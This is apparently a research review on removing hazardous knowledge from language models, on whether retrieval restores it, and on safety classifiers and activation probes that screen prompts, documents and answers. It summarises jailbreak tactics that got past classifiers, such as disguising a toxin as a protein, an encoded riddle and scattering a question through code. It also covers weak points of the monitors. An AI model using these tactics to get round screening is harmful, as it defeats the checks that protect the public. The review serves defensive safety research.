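These findings suggest that shallow removal leaves much of a model's ability to recognize hazardous text intact, though no experiment here tests this directly. RMU doesn't change the early layers, and the knowledge a model would need to judge a virology paper is probably still in its weights. Recognition may also be spread across layers in a way that a local edit would miss. *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (2026) fitted toxicity probes to many layers of Llama-3.1-8B and found that most pairs of layers represented toxicity in quite different directions (cosine similarity below 0.5).

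A model that still recognizes hazardous text after unlearning may not be able to refuse it. If the decision to refuse forms in the later layers, RMU prevents it by sending those layers a meaningless vector. A developer could perhaps still use the recognition by monitoring the edited layer for unusually large activations and stopping the model when they appear. This would take little compute, but it would detect only the general subject, so it would also stop the model on a harmless vaccine survey.

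The more knowledge a method removes, the less the model has with which to tell a dangerous experiment from a routine one, though it may still notice an unfamiliar subject, as the token-filtered models did with medicine. Some methods may also remove the parts of a model that recognize hazardous text. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) describes a method for mixture-of-experts models, in which a router sends each token to a few of many subnetworks, called experts. The method concentrates hazardous knowledge in certain experts, then removes them along with the part of the router that directs tokens to them, which is itself a kind of detector. Because some hazardous knowledge remains elsewhere, the method then applies RMU, which trains a new detector in the remaining network.

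Deeper unlearning does not necessarily do more damage to neighboring subjects. In Glarou and Jaggi's largest models, DETER was much harder to undo than RMU but harmed performance in biology about half as much. They did not test whether the models recognized or refused medical text, so it is unknown whether DETER also preserves recognition. They leave the study of how such methods change a model's internal representations to future work.

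How much this matters depends on whether the developer releases the model's weights. If so, the removal has to survive fine-tuning, and that kind of removal is the most likely to weaken the model's ability to recognize hazardous text. A developer who keeps the weights private can use a shallower edit, and Li and colleagues proposed RMU mainly for such models. A shallower edit could leave most of the model's understanding in place, but the developer would still have to train the model to refuse.

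## When a search supplies the missing knowledge

A search tool, or a user who pastes in a paper, can supply a model with facts that its developer removed. Researchers have fairly good evidence that the model can then use those facts, but they know much less about whether it will recognize that it should refuse.

### Why perfect removal is not enough

Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues (2024), in *UnUnlearning*, argue that no form of unlearning can stop a model from using knowledge in its prompt. Their argument relies on in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a concept or a task from its prompt without any change to its weights. Call the original model $M$, the forbidden material $\hat{X}$ and the model after unlearning $\hat{M}$. They claim that a user can find a prompt for which

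$$\hat{M}(\text{prompt} + \hat{X}) \approx M(\hat{X})$$

With that prompt, the unlearned model responds to the forbidden material much as the original model did. They illustrate this with animals.

1. A model knows that anything with ears, eyes and a tail is a cat, that a big, striped cat is a tiger, and that a big, striped thing that gallops is a zebra.
2. The developer forbids the subject of tigers and removes the concept perfectly.
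3. The model still knows what "big", "striped" and "cat" mean. The developer can't remove "striped" without damaging what the model knows about zebras.
4. A user describes a tiger in the prompt as a big, striped cat, perhaps under an invented name, and the model can reason about tigers again.

The prompt in the example works even after exact unlearning, the strictest standard, which produces a model indistinguishable from one that never trained on the material. A better unlearning method therefore wouldn't stop the prompt from working, and the argument also applies to filtering training data. Shumailov and colleagues conclude that developers also need to filter queries and responses, either inside the model or outside it.

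They ran no experiments, and they don't expect content filtering to be reliable either. Whether a query is harmful can depend on its context, and a user can split a forbidden task into parts that look harmless. A developer could instead teach the model that some knowledge is off limits, but would have to foresee the harmful uses. Even a refusal can help a malicious user by showing which recipes are worth pursuing.

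The tiger example also points to a problem that Shumailov and colleagues don't discuss with filtering inside the model. When a user describes a big, striped cat without using the forbidden word, the original model can recognize the animal and decline to answer, but the unlearned model no longer has the concept it would need to recognize it.

In this argument, the user must already have the missing knowledge to supply it to the model. With a search tool, the user doesn't need to have it. O'Brien and colleagues note that a person could use the same search tool without the model, so the model probably adds little. That is persuasive for a single, plainly written web page, but less so when the model has to find a dozen technical papers, combine them and explain them to someone who couldn't have understood them alone.

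### Questions with and without the passage

O'Brien and colleagues tested whether filtered models can use hazardous knowledge from their context. They had pretrained several models with the same design on 550 billion tokens each. To replace the deleted documents, they trained the filtered models on the remaining text slightly more than once. Differences in the models' knowledge therefore come from the filtering, not the amount of training.

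The filtering had worked reasonably well. On the WMDP biology questions that other models couldn't guess from the answer options alone, the unfiltered model scored 43.0 percent and the strictly filtered model 35.4 percent. In a harder version, where the models had to rate each answer without seeing the others, they scored 36.3 and 24.4 percent. Guessing would give 25 percent.

For the retrieval test, the researchers had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write a multiple-choice question about each of 1,000 abstracts from the biology papers that accompany WMDP. They wanted questions that an expert could answer from memory and that a nonexpert would find hard without the abstract but trivial with it. To prevent shortcuts, they told Claude not to make the correct answer the longest. They also told it to write questions that made sense on their own, without referring to the paper. The models then answered every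 question twice, once from memory (closed-book) and once with the abstract in the prompt (open-book).

The filtered model did little better than guessing when tested closed-book, but scored just below the unfiltered model when tested open-book. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the best performance may require knowledge in the weights as well as in the context. This is plausible because they instructed Claude to write questions that need "solid background knowledge" as well as the paper. That instruction fits poorly with the aim of making the questions trivial for nonexperts.

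O'Brien and colleagues also tested filtered models with circuit breaking, which disrupts a model's activations on hazardous text. These models resisted answering correctly even when the abstract was in the prompt. The published chart has no result for circuit breaking on an unfiltered model, so it is unclear how much the filtering contributed. None of the defenses stopped an attack that combined fine-tuning with putting the abstract in the prompt.

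These results show that a model can use text it is given on a subject it never learned, but not whether it would notice that the text is hazardous or refuse to use it. O'Brien and colleagues gave their models no formal instruction tuning, and their questions offered four answers and no way to decline.

The test also made retrieval easier than usual, because every abstract contained the answer and the model saw no irrelevant or conflicting documents. A filtered model with a real search engine would probably do worse on the same questions. But a real search can return the whole paper, including methods that the abstract leaves out.

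The circuit-breaking result is a little more informative about recognition, since the method relies on some internal distinction between hazardous and other text. But circuit breaking trains a model on hazardous text, so it may have taught the filtered models this distinction rather than relied on one that survived filtering. The retrieval test also had no harmless biology passages, so it can't show whether these models could still read a vaccine survey.

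O'Brien and colleagues see a possible benefit in a filtered model's ability to use supplied text. A company that keeps its weights private could let only trusted users connect the model to a database of sensitive papers. The model then wouldn't have to judge which papers are dangerous, because the company would have decided who may read them. This works only for a database the company controls, not for the open web.

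### Two predictions about refusal

There are two plausible but opposite predictions about how a retrieved document affects a model's refusals. To take a harmless example, suppose a developer has removed all knowledge of pottery glazes from a model and then trained it to decline questions about them.

The first prediction is that a refusal based on missing knowledge will weaken when the answer is in the context. If a user asks at what temperature to fire tenmoku, a dark glaze, a model without the answer declines. Once it can search, it finds a page that gives the temperature as about 1,280 °C. The model copies numbers from pages on every other subject, so it no longer has a reason to decline. If the developer had wanted to keep glaze recipes secret, the search would have bypassed both the removal and the refusal.

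This prediction depends on what the model learned to associate with refusal. Rathi and Radford think their filtered models refused medical questions because the words were unfamiliar. The word "tenmoku" is just as unfamiliar after the search, and the page probably adds more unfamiliar words. A model that refuses because of unfamiliar words might therefore still refuse after the search, or even become more likely to, while a model that refuses because it lacks an answer would not. However, a page that defines its terms may make them easier for the model to process.

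The second prediction is that the document will restore the model's ability to recognize the hazard along with the missing knowledge. Suppose the same model has learned from general safety training to warn people about anything that could poison them. A user asks for the recipe for a glossy yellow glaze found on old kitchen jugs. The model has no knowledge that such glazes often contained lead, so without search it can't recognize a problem with the request.

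The search then returns a museum page whose stated purpose is to help restorers repair display pieces. It contains the words "lead" and "toxic", and it includes a warning not to eat from anything with this glaze. The page helps the model judge the request better than it would without it. The model still has knowledge of lead poisoning from ordinary text, so any of these cues could be enough for it to warn the user.

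The result could differ if the search returned a potter's notebook with a list of chemical formulas and firing times. To recognize the danger, the model would have to know that PbO is lead oxide. A model that had lost only its knowledge of glazes would probably recognize the formula, but one that had also lost much of its chemistry might not. The second prediction is most likely to hold for documents where the danger is explicit, and for removal that leaves related subjects intact.

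A single document can remove one reason to refuse while supplying another. The museum page gives the model both the recipe and the warning. Even if the model recognizes the danger, it still has to refuse, and experiments on ordinary models suggest that retrieval often interferes with that step.

### Retrieval makes ordinary models less safe

*RAG LLMs are Not Safer* (An, Zhang and Dredze, 2025) compared eleven chat models with and without retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a model answers from retrieved documents. None of the models had undergone knowledge removal. The researchers asked 5,592 harmful questions. With retrieval, they gave the models the five most relevant paragraphs of English Wikipedia for each question and told them to answer only from those paragraphs. A safety classifier, Llama Guard 2, then labeled the responses safe or unsafe.

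Eight of the eleven models gave unsafe responses much more often with retrieval. Llama-3-8B's rate of unsafe responses rose from 0.3 to 9.2 percent, and the number of risk categories in which it gave them rose from 7 of 16 to all 16. Telling the models to use their own knowledge as well as the documents made almost no difference.

An and colleagues had two models check the search results to find out whether dangerous documents were the cause. They counted a set of five paragraphs as unsafe if both models flagged at least one paragraph in it. Only 5.3 percent of the sets were unsafe, mostly because of articles on well-known malware. The table gives the percentage of unsafe responses for seven of the models.

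| Model | No documents | Safe documents | Unsafe documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.3 | 0.7 | 6.8 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.3 | 7.9 | 31.5 |
| Llama-3-70B | 1.8 | 6.9 | 34.6 |
| Gemma-7B | 3.4 | 2.2 | 15.9 |
| GPT-4o | 3.6 | 11.4 | 38.3 |
| Mistral-7B v0.3 | 20.5 | 35.0 | 73.9 |
| Zephyr-7B | 38.5 | 36.7 | 76.9 |

Unsafe documents made unsafe responses much more likely, but such documents were so rare that 81.8 percent of Llama-3-8B's unsafe responses followed safe ones. Even one paragraph could change a model's behavior considerably, and more paragraphs tended to make it worse.

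The last column probably overstates the effect of the documents themselves. Questions about malware make up much of it, and models may be more willing to answer those than questions about other harms. The instructions also differed between the two settings. With retrieval, the models were told to answer from the documents, and this alone might make them more compliant. An and colleagues similarly suggest that safety training teaches a model to refuse direct questions but not to refuse when its task is to summarize sources.

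Gemma-7B, however, looked safe with retrieval because it was often failing to find the answer rather than detecting a hazard. On harmless questions with Wikipedia paragraphs, it answered only 42.5 percent correctly and refused 22.2 percent, while no other model refused more than 4.7 percent. A model whose knowledge of a subject has been removed might look safe for the same reason if it reads technical papers poorly, but a model that read them better would lack that protection.

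An and colleagues found two ways that safe documents led to unsafe answers. Sometimes a model put harmless information to a harmful use. For example, one model turned a document about police using GPS trackers to follow vehicles into advice on evading pursuit. At other times, a model did not follow its instructions and added unsafe content from its own memory that it would not have revealed without the documents.

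Knowledge removal should largely prevent the second pattern, because a model that never learned virology has little dangerous virology to add from memory. It would do much less to prevent the first, which takes general reasoning and a document to work from. A filtered model with search might therefore give less dangerous answers than an ordinary model, even if it refuses no more often.

The most important result for the worry about removal is that Llama-3-8B refused less often when given documents, even though its weights were unchanged and it had lost no knowledge. It almost never gave an unsafe response to the same questions on their own, so in most cases it could presumably tell that they were harmful. If a filtered model also refused less often with search than without, the filtering might not be the cause, and only a comparison with an unfiltered model could show whether it was.

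### Separating the answer from the topic

A retrieved document can affect refusals because it contains the answer, because it is about a harmful subject, or because it makes the prompt longer. To separate these causes, Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026), in *RAG-Safety-Bench*, skipped the search step and gave the models chosen Wikipedia articles directly. In one condition, an article contained the answer to the harmful question. In another, the articles were on the same topic but lacked the answer, such as an article on blast walls for a question about explosives. In a third, they were random harmless articles, such as one on climate change and birds.

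They tested five open models of 7 to 14 billion parameters on 346 questions. The questions cover many kinds of harm, from fraud to self-harm, and only five concern biological weapons. Another language model compared each response with the expected answer. The table gives the percentage of correct responses and each model's accuracy on harmless questions when it had an article containing the answer.

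| Model | Harmless question, answer in article | Harmful question, no article | Answer in article | Same topic, no answer | Random article |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 90.1 | 25.7 | 74.9 | 8.7 | 2.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 87.8 | 6.4 | 41.3 | 4.3 | 0.3 |
| Ministral-3-8B | 84.4 | 26.0 | 90.7 | 18.8 | 0.9 |
| Phi-4-14B | 91.9 | 10.4 | 41.0 | 12.7 | 3.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 82.4 | 15.9 | 82.9 | 17.3 | 2.3 |

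All five models gave far more correct answers to harmful questions when they were given an article that contained the answer. This doesn't show that they refused less often, since a model without an article might have tried to help and got the answer wrong. But the share of responses rated unsafe by at least two of three safety classifiers was also highest in this condition for every model.

Random articles produced the fewest unsafe responses, so length alone is unlikely to explain why retrieval weakens safety, at least with this amount of text. With articles on the same topic, the share of unsafe responses rose slightly for Phi-4 and more clearly for Qwen2.5, but for the other three models it was about the same as with no article, or lower. This only partly agrees with An and colleagues, who found that documents rated as safe made most models less safe. Some of the paragraphs they counted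 as safe may have contained part of an answer.

Indira Saravanan and Fraser distinguish a model that is unwilling to answer from one that can't find the answer in its documents, and they argue that only the first is really safe. This distinction matters for the first prediction. In the table, Gemma-3 answered 2.0 percent of the harmful questions correctly when given random articles and 74.9 percent when given the right one. If it looked safe with random articles, that was mainly because it lacked the information. A model without hazardous knowledge is in a similar position whenever it works without search.

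The first column helps show how unwilling the models still were to answer harmful questions. Llama-3.1 and Phi-4 found about 90 percent of the answers to harmless questions but only about 41 percent of the answers to harmful ones. The articles contained the answers to both sets, so refusals probably account for much of the gap. Ministral-3 showed no such gap. The comparison is rough because the two sets may differ in difficulty, but it suggests that some models can still refuse a harmful question when the retrieved text contains the answer. Those models still had their knowledge of the subjects, and these results don't show whether they needed it to refuse.

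Models that were better at reading harmless articles tended to give fewer correct answers to harmful questions (correlation −0.70). Indira Saravanan and Fraser had expected better readers to be less safe, and suggest that the more capable models may also have better safeguards. With only five models, the correlation is weak evidence for this explanation, but it counts against the idea that safe models are simply poor readers.

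A search agent, which decides what to look up, has to recognize a hazard even earlier. *SafeSearch* (2025) studied such agents with 3 and 7 billion parameters and found that they were more likely to produce harmful outputs, especially when they made unsafe searches. Some of this link may reflect the users' requests, since a harmful request can lead to both a harmful search and a harmful answer. The researchers then used reinforcement learning to reward safe search queries and penalize unsafe ones, alongside rewards for the final answer. The resulting agent produced over 90 percent fewer harmful outputs than one trained only to be useful, and it answered ordinary questions about as well.

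These agents searched a local copy of Wikipedia from 2018, which contains much less dangerous material than the open web. Still, the training shows that retrieval need not make a model unsafe, and that the search query is a good place to intervene. Missing knowledge could also matter most at the query stage, because the agent has not yet read a document that might restore its ability to recognize the hazard. An agent whose virology knowledge had been removed would have to judge the query from the user's words and its remaining general knowledge.

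### The missing comparison

None of these experiments compared how often a model refuses hazardous documents with and without knowledge of their subject. An and colleagues, Indira Saravanan and Fraser, and *SafeSearch* measured safety but used models that had kept their knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues had the pair of models this comparison needs, identical except for the filtering, but did not train them to refuse. The two predictions therefore remain untested on refusal, the most important case.

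O'Brien and colleagues released their models, so another team could run the comparison. The team would give the filtered and unfiltered models the same refusal training, then ask each model hazardous questions with no document, with a document on the same topic, and with a document containing the answer. The team would also need harmless biology documents and a copy of each hazardous document with the warnings and stated purpose removed.

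If the filtered model refuses because it lacks the knowledge to answer, its refusal rate should drop more than the unfiltered model's when the context contains the answer. If documents can restore the filtered model's ability to recognize hazards, the two models should refuse about equally often when a document states its dangers, and the filtered model should refuse less often than the unfiltered one when those warnings are removed.

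If these two models showed no difference, the result would be hard to interpret, because even the unfiltered model might know too little virology to recognize a dangerous paper that carries no warnings. It answered only 52.8 percent of WMDP's biology questions correctly, compared with 72.4 percent for Llama-3.1-8B.

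## Screening by a separate classifier that keeps the knowledge

If removing hazardous knowledge weakens a model's ability to recognize hazardous text, the developer can use a separate classifier, trained on hazardous material, for that task. The generator, which lacks the hazardous knowledge, writes the answers, and the classifier checks them along with the prompts and the retrieved documents. The system can then catch a dangerous paper that the generator fails to recognize, as long as the classifier recognizes it.

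### One request, step by step

In the earlier case, a user asks for recent research on a virus, and the generator has lost most of its knowledge of virology.

1. The classifier reads the prompt. A request for recent research looks harmless, so it passes.
2. The generator writes a search query, and the search returns five papers.
3. The classifier reads each paper before the generator does. Four are routine. The fifth has a table of mutations that help the virus spread, and the classifier withholds it.
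4. The generator summarizes the other four.
5. The classifier reads the summary as it appears, alongside the prompt and the papers, and stops the answer if its hazard score passes a threshold.

If the classifier misses the fifth paper at step 3, it can still catch the danger at step 5, but it will often miss it again, particularly if the summary keeps the paper's neutral wording. Checking every document also increases false alarms. If the classifier wrongly flags 0.1 percent of harmless documents and its errors are independent, a request that retrieves 20 of them would lose at least one about 2 percent of the time.

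The main studies of such classifiers tested steps 1 and 5 but not step 3, so the error rates they report may not apply to retrieved papers.

### Who proposes the split, and who objects

O'Brien and colleagues call for several layers of defense because their filtered models could still use hazardous text in their context. For models with private weights, they see filtering as a useful addition to input classifiers, which are unlikely to stop every attack. Rathi and Radford also want several layers, and suggest that a developer could offer the public a filtered model and trusted users a fully capable one. Neither team says that the classifier must have hazardous knowledge that the generator lacks, but this follows fairly directly from their advice.

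Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025) warn in *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* that removing dual-use knowledge can leave blind spots in a model's safety mechanisms, so good guardrails may require some of the knowledge a developer wants to remove. For example, a model without a detailed understanding of security vulnerabilities might fail to identify and avoid similar ones elsewhere. They present this as a practical dilemma and did not test it experimentally. A separate classifier would partly resolve the dilemma because it could flag vulnerable code, but the generator still wouldn't know how to write the code safely.

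Rathi and Radford say that most leading developers already do basic data filtering, and Google has put misuse detectors into Gemini. But basic filtering doesn't necessarily remove a whole subject, and none of these teams tested a generator without hazardous knowledge together with a classifier that has it. Anyone who runs a model from public weights can leave the classifier out, so this arrangement only suits models that the developer hosts.

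### A standalone classifier

The three main designs differ in where the classifier's knowledge comes from. A standalone classifier has its own weights, so it can contain knowledge that the generator lacks. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic builds one.

1. The developer writes a "constitution", a list of harmful categories (such as purifying restricted chemicals) and harmless ones (such as high-school chemistry).
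2. A helpful-only model, which has had no training to refuse, writes example prompts and answers for each category.
3. Other programs translate and paraphrase the examples and wrap them in known jailbreaks.
4. The developer fine-tunes a language model to label the results as harmful or harmless.

The second step requires a model with enough knowledge of the hazardous subject to write realistic examples. If a developer filters its pretraining data once and builds every model on what remains, it will have no such model, and the classifier will start with the same gaps in knowledge as the generator. Separating the two therefore works only if the developer keeps at least one model with that knowledge in-house or gets its examples from human experts.

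Sharma and colleagues fine-tuned two classifiers from Claude 3.5 Haiku, one for prompts and one for answers, to protect the larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet against requests about chemical weapons. The protected system blocked over 95 percent of attempts using types of jailbreak left out of training, compared with 14 percent for Sonnet alone. The refusal rate on ordinary traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points, and the classifiers added 23.7 percent to the cost of running the model. False alarms rose more noticeably on chemistry questions, where a developer would most want the classifier to be selective.

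A detection rate means little without the false-alarm rate. Paid testers spent more than 3,000 hours attacking an earlier prototype, and none found a jailbreak that worked on all ten target questions. But the prototype also refused about 44 percent of ordinary traffic.

One of the testers' two most successful tactics was to reword a question to look harmless, for instance by calling a toxin a protein. Sharma and colleagues think many of the resulting answers were less useful than their grades implied. Still, a classifier can recognize that such a question is hazardous only if it can identify which protein the user means.

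Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, found another weakness in this design. One classifier reads the prompt and the other reads the answer, so neither sees both. In their example, a riddle about making hydrochloric acid, the prompt calls the acid "winter's breath" and its ingredients "sun's fire" and "sea's gift". The model replies in the same terms, so the answer alone reads like a fairy tale. They replaced the pair with an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the prompt. This classifier still needs some knowledge of chemistry to solve the riddle.

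### A probe on the generator's activations

An external classifier has to process every token again, which is expensive. A probe avoids this by reusing the activations that the generator has already computed. At token $t$, Cunningham and colleagues' linear probe estimates the chance that the exchange is harmful as

$$p_t = \sigma(w^\top \psi_t + b)$$

where $\psi_t$ is the generator's activations from all its layers, $w$ and $b$ are learned from labeled exchanges, and $\sigma$ converts the weighted sum to a number between 0 and 1. They estimate that such a probe on a 27-billion-parameter model takes about 377,000 operations per token. A small external classifier with 4 billion parameters takes about 8 billion.

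A probe that monitors an answer must score it before it is finished, but the probe's training labels describe whole exchanges. A harmful exchange may begin with a page of harmless text, and ordinary training would teach the probe to flag that page. Cunningham and colleagues therefore average the raw scores over 16 tokens and weight each position's training error by $e^{\bar z_t}$, where $\bar z_t$ is the averaged score before $\sigma$ is applied. If three positions have averaged scores of −4, −2 and 3, they get about 0.1, 0.7 and 99.2 percent of the weight. The harmless opening then has little effect on training, while a confident false alarm in a harmless exchange is penalized heavily.

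In the final system, the probe checks every exchange and passes suspicious ones, about 5.5 percent of traffic, to an external classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5. The decision on those exchanges combines the probe's and the classifier's scores. The table compares this system with earlier ones. A serious vulnerability is an attack that got sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions.

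| System | Relative computing cost | Serious vulnerabilities per 1,000 test queries | Ordinary traffic refused (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 100 | 0.0187 | 0.073 |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.0089 | 0.038 |
| Small exchange classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 0.0088 | 0.036 |
| Probe, then probe and external classifier | 3.5 | 0.0051 | 0.050 |

There is convincing evidence that screening with the probe takes far less compute, and the probe doesn't seem to have made screening obviously worse. The ranking by safety is less certain, because the last three rates come from only two, five and one vulnerabilities.

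But the probe can only draw on what the generator has learned. Rathi and Radford's probes on filtered models could still separate medical from other text, but those on token-filtered models did badly at telling one medical field from another. On this evidence, a probe on a generator that lacks hazardous knowledge could probably still identify a paper as virology but would be less reliable at classifying it as dangerous. Even with Claude Sonnet 4, the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the external classifiers did.

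A weaker probe could still handle the first stage, which only has to send the right exchanges to the second. Cunningham and colleagues note that OpenAI's first stage only detects whether the content is about biology. A probe that could only do this would send more harmless papers to the external classifier, which would make screening cost more. If the probe became useless, the developer could use the two external classifiers in the third row, at about eight times the cost of the final system. So for a developer with a good external classifier, the generator's ignorance may mainly make screening more expensive rather than less safe.

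### The generator as its own judge

A developer can also ask the generator itself whether a prompt is harmful before letting it answer. This takes no extra training, but it relies most directly on the generator's knowledge. A model whose knowledge of how an attack works has been removed would have to use the same weights to recognize one. The screening instructions could list hazardous categories, which might replace some of the missing knowledge but would do little to help it recognize an unlabeled table of mutations.

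*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) allows this design to be compared with probes. The team built probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash, and compared them with Gemini models instructed to classify the same prompts. When Flash is the classifier, it is judging its own input.

Some of their prompts are close to a million tokens long, with a harmful request placed before, between or after large amounts of harmless code. Of all the prompts in the classifier studies, these most resemble a long retrieved document with a dangerous passage in it. A probe that averages its scores over the whole prompt fails on them. Suppose 100 hazardous tokens score 5 each and 9,900 harmless ones score −1. The average is −0.94, so the document passes. A probe that takes the highest average over any ten neighboring tokens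 gives 5 and catches it. This probe also learns which tokens to weight most. The table gives error rates in percent for both kinds of probe and for three Gemini models.

| Method | Harmless security questions flagged | Harmless long prompts flagged | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Attacks hidden in a story missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flash judging its own input | 14.1 | 0.7 | 8.6 | 6.1 | 20.7 |
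| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6.7 | 0.2 | 16.0 | 13.4 | 33.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 25.5 | 0.2 | 11.4 | 55.4 | 41.8 |
| Probe, highest ten-token average | 6.7 | 1.2 | 8.6 | 3.0 | 42.5 |
| Probe, overall average | 11.4 | 0.5 | 13.7 | 99.1 | 47.6 |

The better probe matched Flash on short attacks and did better on long ones, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. However, it missed twice as many attacks hidden in stories as Flash did. A variant of the probe that combined its scores differently missed only 23.0 percent of those attacks, though it flagged more harmless prompts of some kinds. Recognizing such attacks may therefore not require a full model.

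Kramár and colleagues got a lower overall error by combining the two methods, using the probe for clear cases and Flash only for uncertain ones. Such a combination can have a lower error than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, although the uncertainty on the error rates is wide.

These error rates aren't comparable with Anthropic's, because Kramár and colleagues included harmless questions that closely resemble attacks, such as requests to explain a famous data breach. Their results are therefore a better guide to how well a classifier distinguishes hazardous text from harmless text. Neither team compared generators with and without the relevant knowledge, so we can only guess how much of a generator's ignorance would carry over to a probe or a self-judging model.

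### How much the classifier has to know

Larger classifiers usually perform better. Sharma and colleagues trained classifiers from five sizes of the same model series and found that larger ones detected more jailbreaks at the same false-alarm limit. Larger models have more knowledge, but they are also better at reading ciphers and following long prompts, so this result doesn't isolate the effect of knowledge. In the Gemini results, however, Pro missed more attacks of every kind than Flash, though it presumably has more security knowledge. Pro also raised fewer false alarms, so the difference may only reflect a higher threshold for flagging text.

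Rathi and Radford offer a closer look, because they varied the text that a classifier's base model had read. They wanted to label individual tokens as medical or not, and fitted linear probes to several small models for that purpose. The score is F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged tokens that are medical) and recall (the share of medical tokens flagged):

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

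A classifier with a precision of 0.88 and a recall of 0.90 scores 0.89. The validation tokens came from the same mix of academic papers and web pages as the training tokens, but the test tokens came only from educational web pages.

| Base model | F1, validation | F1, test |
|---|---|---|
| ModernBERT-large, a general model with 395 million parameters | 0.794 | 0.812 |
| 65-million-parameter model trained on educational web pages | 0.808 | 0.834 |
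| Two 61-million-parameter models, one reading forward and one backward | 0.830 | 0.880 |
| The same, with half the training text from PubMed | 0.834 | 0.877 |
| The same, enlarged to 113 million parameters | 0.844 | 0.885 |
| The same, enlarged to 224 million parameters | 0.856 | 0.894 |

Small models built for the task beat a larger general one. The test score rose most when a pair of models trained to predict one token after another replaced the 65-million-parameter model, which had learned to fill in masked words from the text on both sides. One model in the pair read forward and the other backward. The pair had almost twice as many parameters in total, which may explain part of the gain. Training on PubMed, a database of medical papers, raised the validation score by 0.004 and lowered the test score by 0.003. Rathi and Radford take the validation gain as a sign that training on the subject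 makes it easier to classify. I think the two results together show no clear benefit.

This doesn't mean that a classifier can do without medical knowledge, because all the base models had been trained on web pages that mention medicine. The task was also to recognize the subject, which takes less knowledge than judging danger. The small classifier learned from labels supplied by much larger, more knowledgeable models. Claude models described the internal features of a 9-billion-parameter model and picked out the medical ones, which Rathi and Radford then used to mark the medical tokens. They expect labeling to become harder as generators grow, because fewer models will be knowledgeable enough to do it.

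*Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), from Anthropic, reports a similar comparison on actual weapons-related text. It tested several ways to find documents about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The test documents were Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers to harmless science questions and a helpful-only version's answers to WMDP questions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best when given written instructions on what to flag, with an F1 of 0.96. A much smaller fine-tuned model scored 0.94.

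Another method used hazardous knowledge more directly. Chen and colleagues trained one model on hazardous documents, then flagged any text that it predicted much better than an ordinary model did. This method scored lower than the other two. Familiarity with hazardous text was evidently less useful than labeled examples or a clear description of what counts as harmful.

The ranking changed when Chen and colleagues filtered real pretraining data. Filtering with the small fine-tuned classifier alone lowered a new model's accuracy on WMDP questions from 33.7 to 30.8 percent, where guessing would give 25. When they added the instructed Sonnet as a second step, accuracy was slightly higher than with no filtering. They suggest this happened because real documents differ from the synthetic ones and harm is hard to define in a prompt. So the more knowledgeable model classified synthetic examples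 better but didn't help with real documents, which a search would also return. The comparison is indirect because they measured what a new model learned, not how many documents each filter missed.

A developer who filters training data could reuse the filter to screen search results. O'Brien and colleagues' second-stage filter was a ModernBERT-large model fine-tuned on about 198,000 documents, including expert-labeled biology documents. It used less than 1 percent of the computation needed to train the language model, which is little enough to run it on every retrieved paper. But the researchers designed their filters to remove too much rather than too little, so this one might also withhold many papers that a vaccine researcher needs.

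### What gets past both

The generator's refusals still matter if the classifier makes mistakes. Let $m$ be the share of hazardous documents that the classifier misses and $r$ the share of those misses that the generator refuses to use. The share that gets through is

$$m \times (1 - r)$$

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the classifier misses 5 percent of hazardous documents. If the generator refuses 80 percent of those, 1 percent of all hazardous documents get through. If removing its hazardous knowledge lowers its refusal rate to 40 percent, 3 percent get through. That is three times as many, but both figures are far below the 20 percent that would get through without the classifier if the generator kept its knowledge and refused 80 percent of all hazardous documents.

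The calculation depends on how often the generator refuses the documents that the classifier missed. A developer is more likely to know how often the generator refuses hazardous documents in general, which can be a very different rate. Suppose there are 1,000 hazardous documents, the classifier misses 50, and the generator would refuse 800 of the 1,000. If the errors are independent, the generator refuses 40 of the 50, and 10 get through. But the classifier probably missed those 50 because they contain no obvious warning signs, which would make them hard for the generator too. If it refuses only 10 of them, 40 get through, although its overall refusal rate is still 80 percent.

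Removing hazardous knowledge from the generator might make its errors less correlated with the classifier's. A generator that keeps the knowledge responds to much the same signs of danger as the classifier, whereas one without it may refuse text because it is unfamiliar. It could then refuse a neutral-looking table of mutations that the classifier had passed. Cunningham and colleagues found that combining a probe with an external classifier blocked more attacks than combining two external classifiers, whose scores were more closely correlated. This suggests that less correlated errors help, but nobody has measured the correlation for a generator without the knowledge.

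The generator's refusals may add little protection against determined attackers. Sharma and colleagues tested a sample of the prompts from their testing program and found that attacks succeeded about 16 percent of the time on a helpful-only model and 14 percent on one trained to refuse. Adding a prompt classifier cut the success rate to 2 percent, and adding an answer classifier as well cut it to 0.5 percent. These results may understate the value of refusals, because the testers had written the prompts to get past a model that already refused. Refusals may matter more when an ordinary user's search happens to return something dangerous.

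Without search, a miss by the classifier does less harm, because the generator has little hazardous knowledge to output. Retrieval can supply the missing knowledge, so the developer relies on the classifier most when the generator can search. Published studies have tested the classifier least in this setting.

### More reasoning for the classifier to read

Rathi and Radford suggest that a model's lack of hazardous knowledge could make the classifier's task easier. A model that knows virology may be able to answer a dangerous question in a few sentences. A model without that knowledge has to look up the terms, compare the papers and work out how they fit together, and it does much of this in its chain of thought, the text it writes before its answer. This extra text gives a classifier more evidence of what the user wants. Rathi and Radford expect this to make classifiers substantially harder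 to jailbreak, though they did not test it.

Cunningham and colleagues have some indirect evidence for this. Attackers split a harmful question into pieces and scattered them through a block of code, and the prompt classifier missed it. The exchange classifier could often detect such attacks once the model began to respond, because the model had to put the pieces back together.

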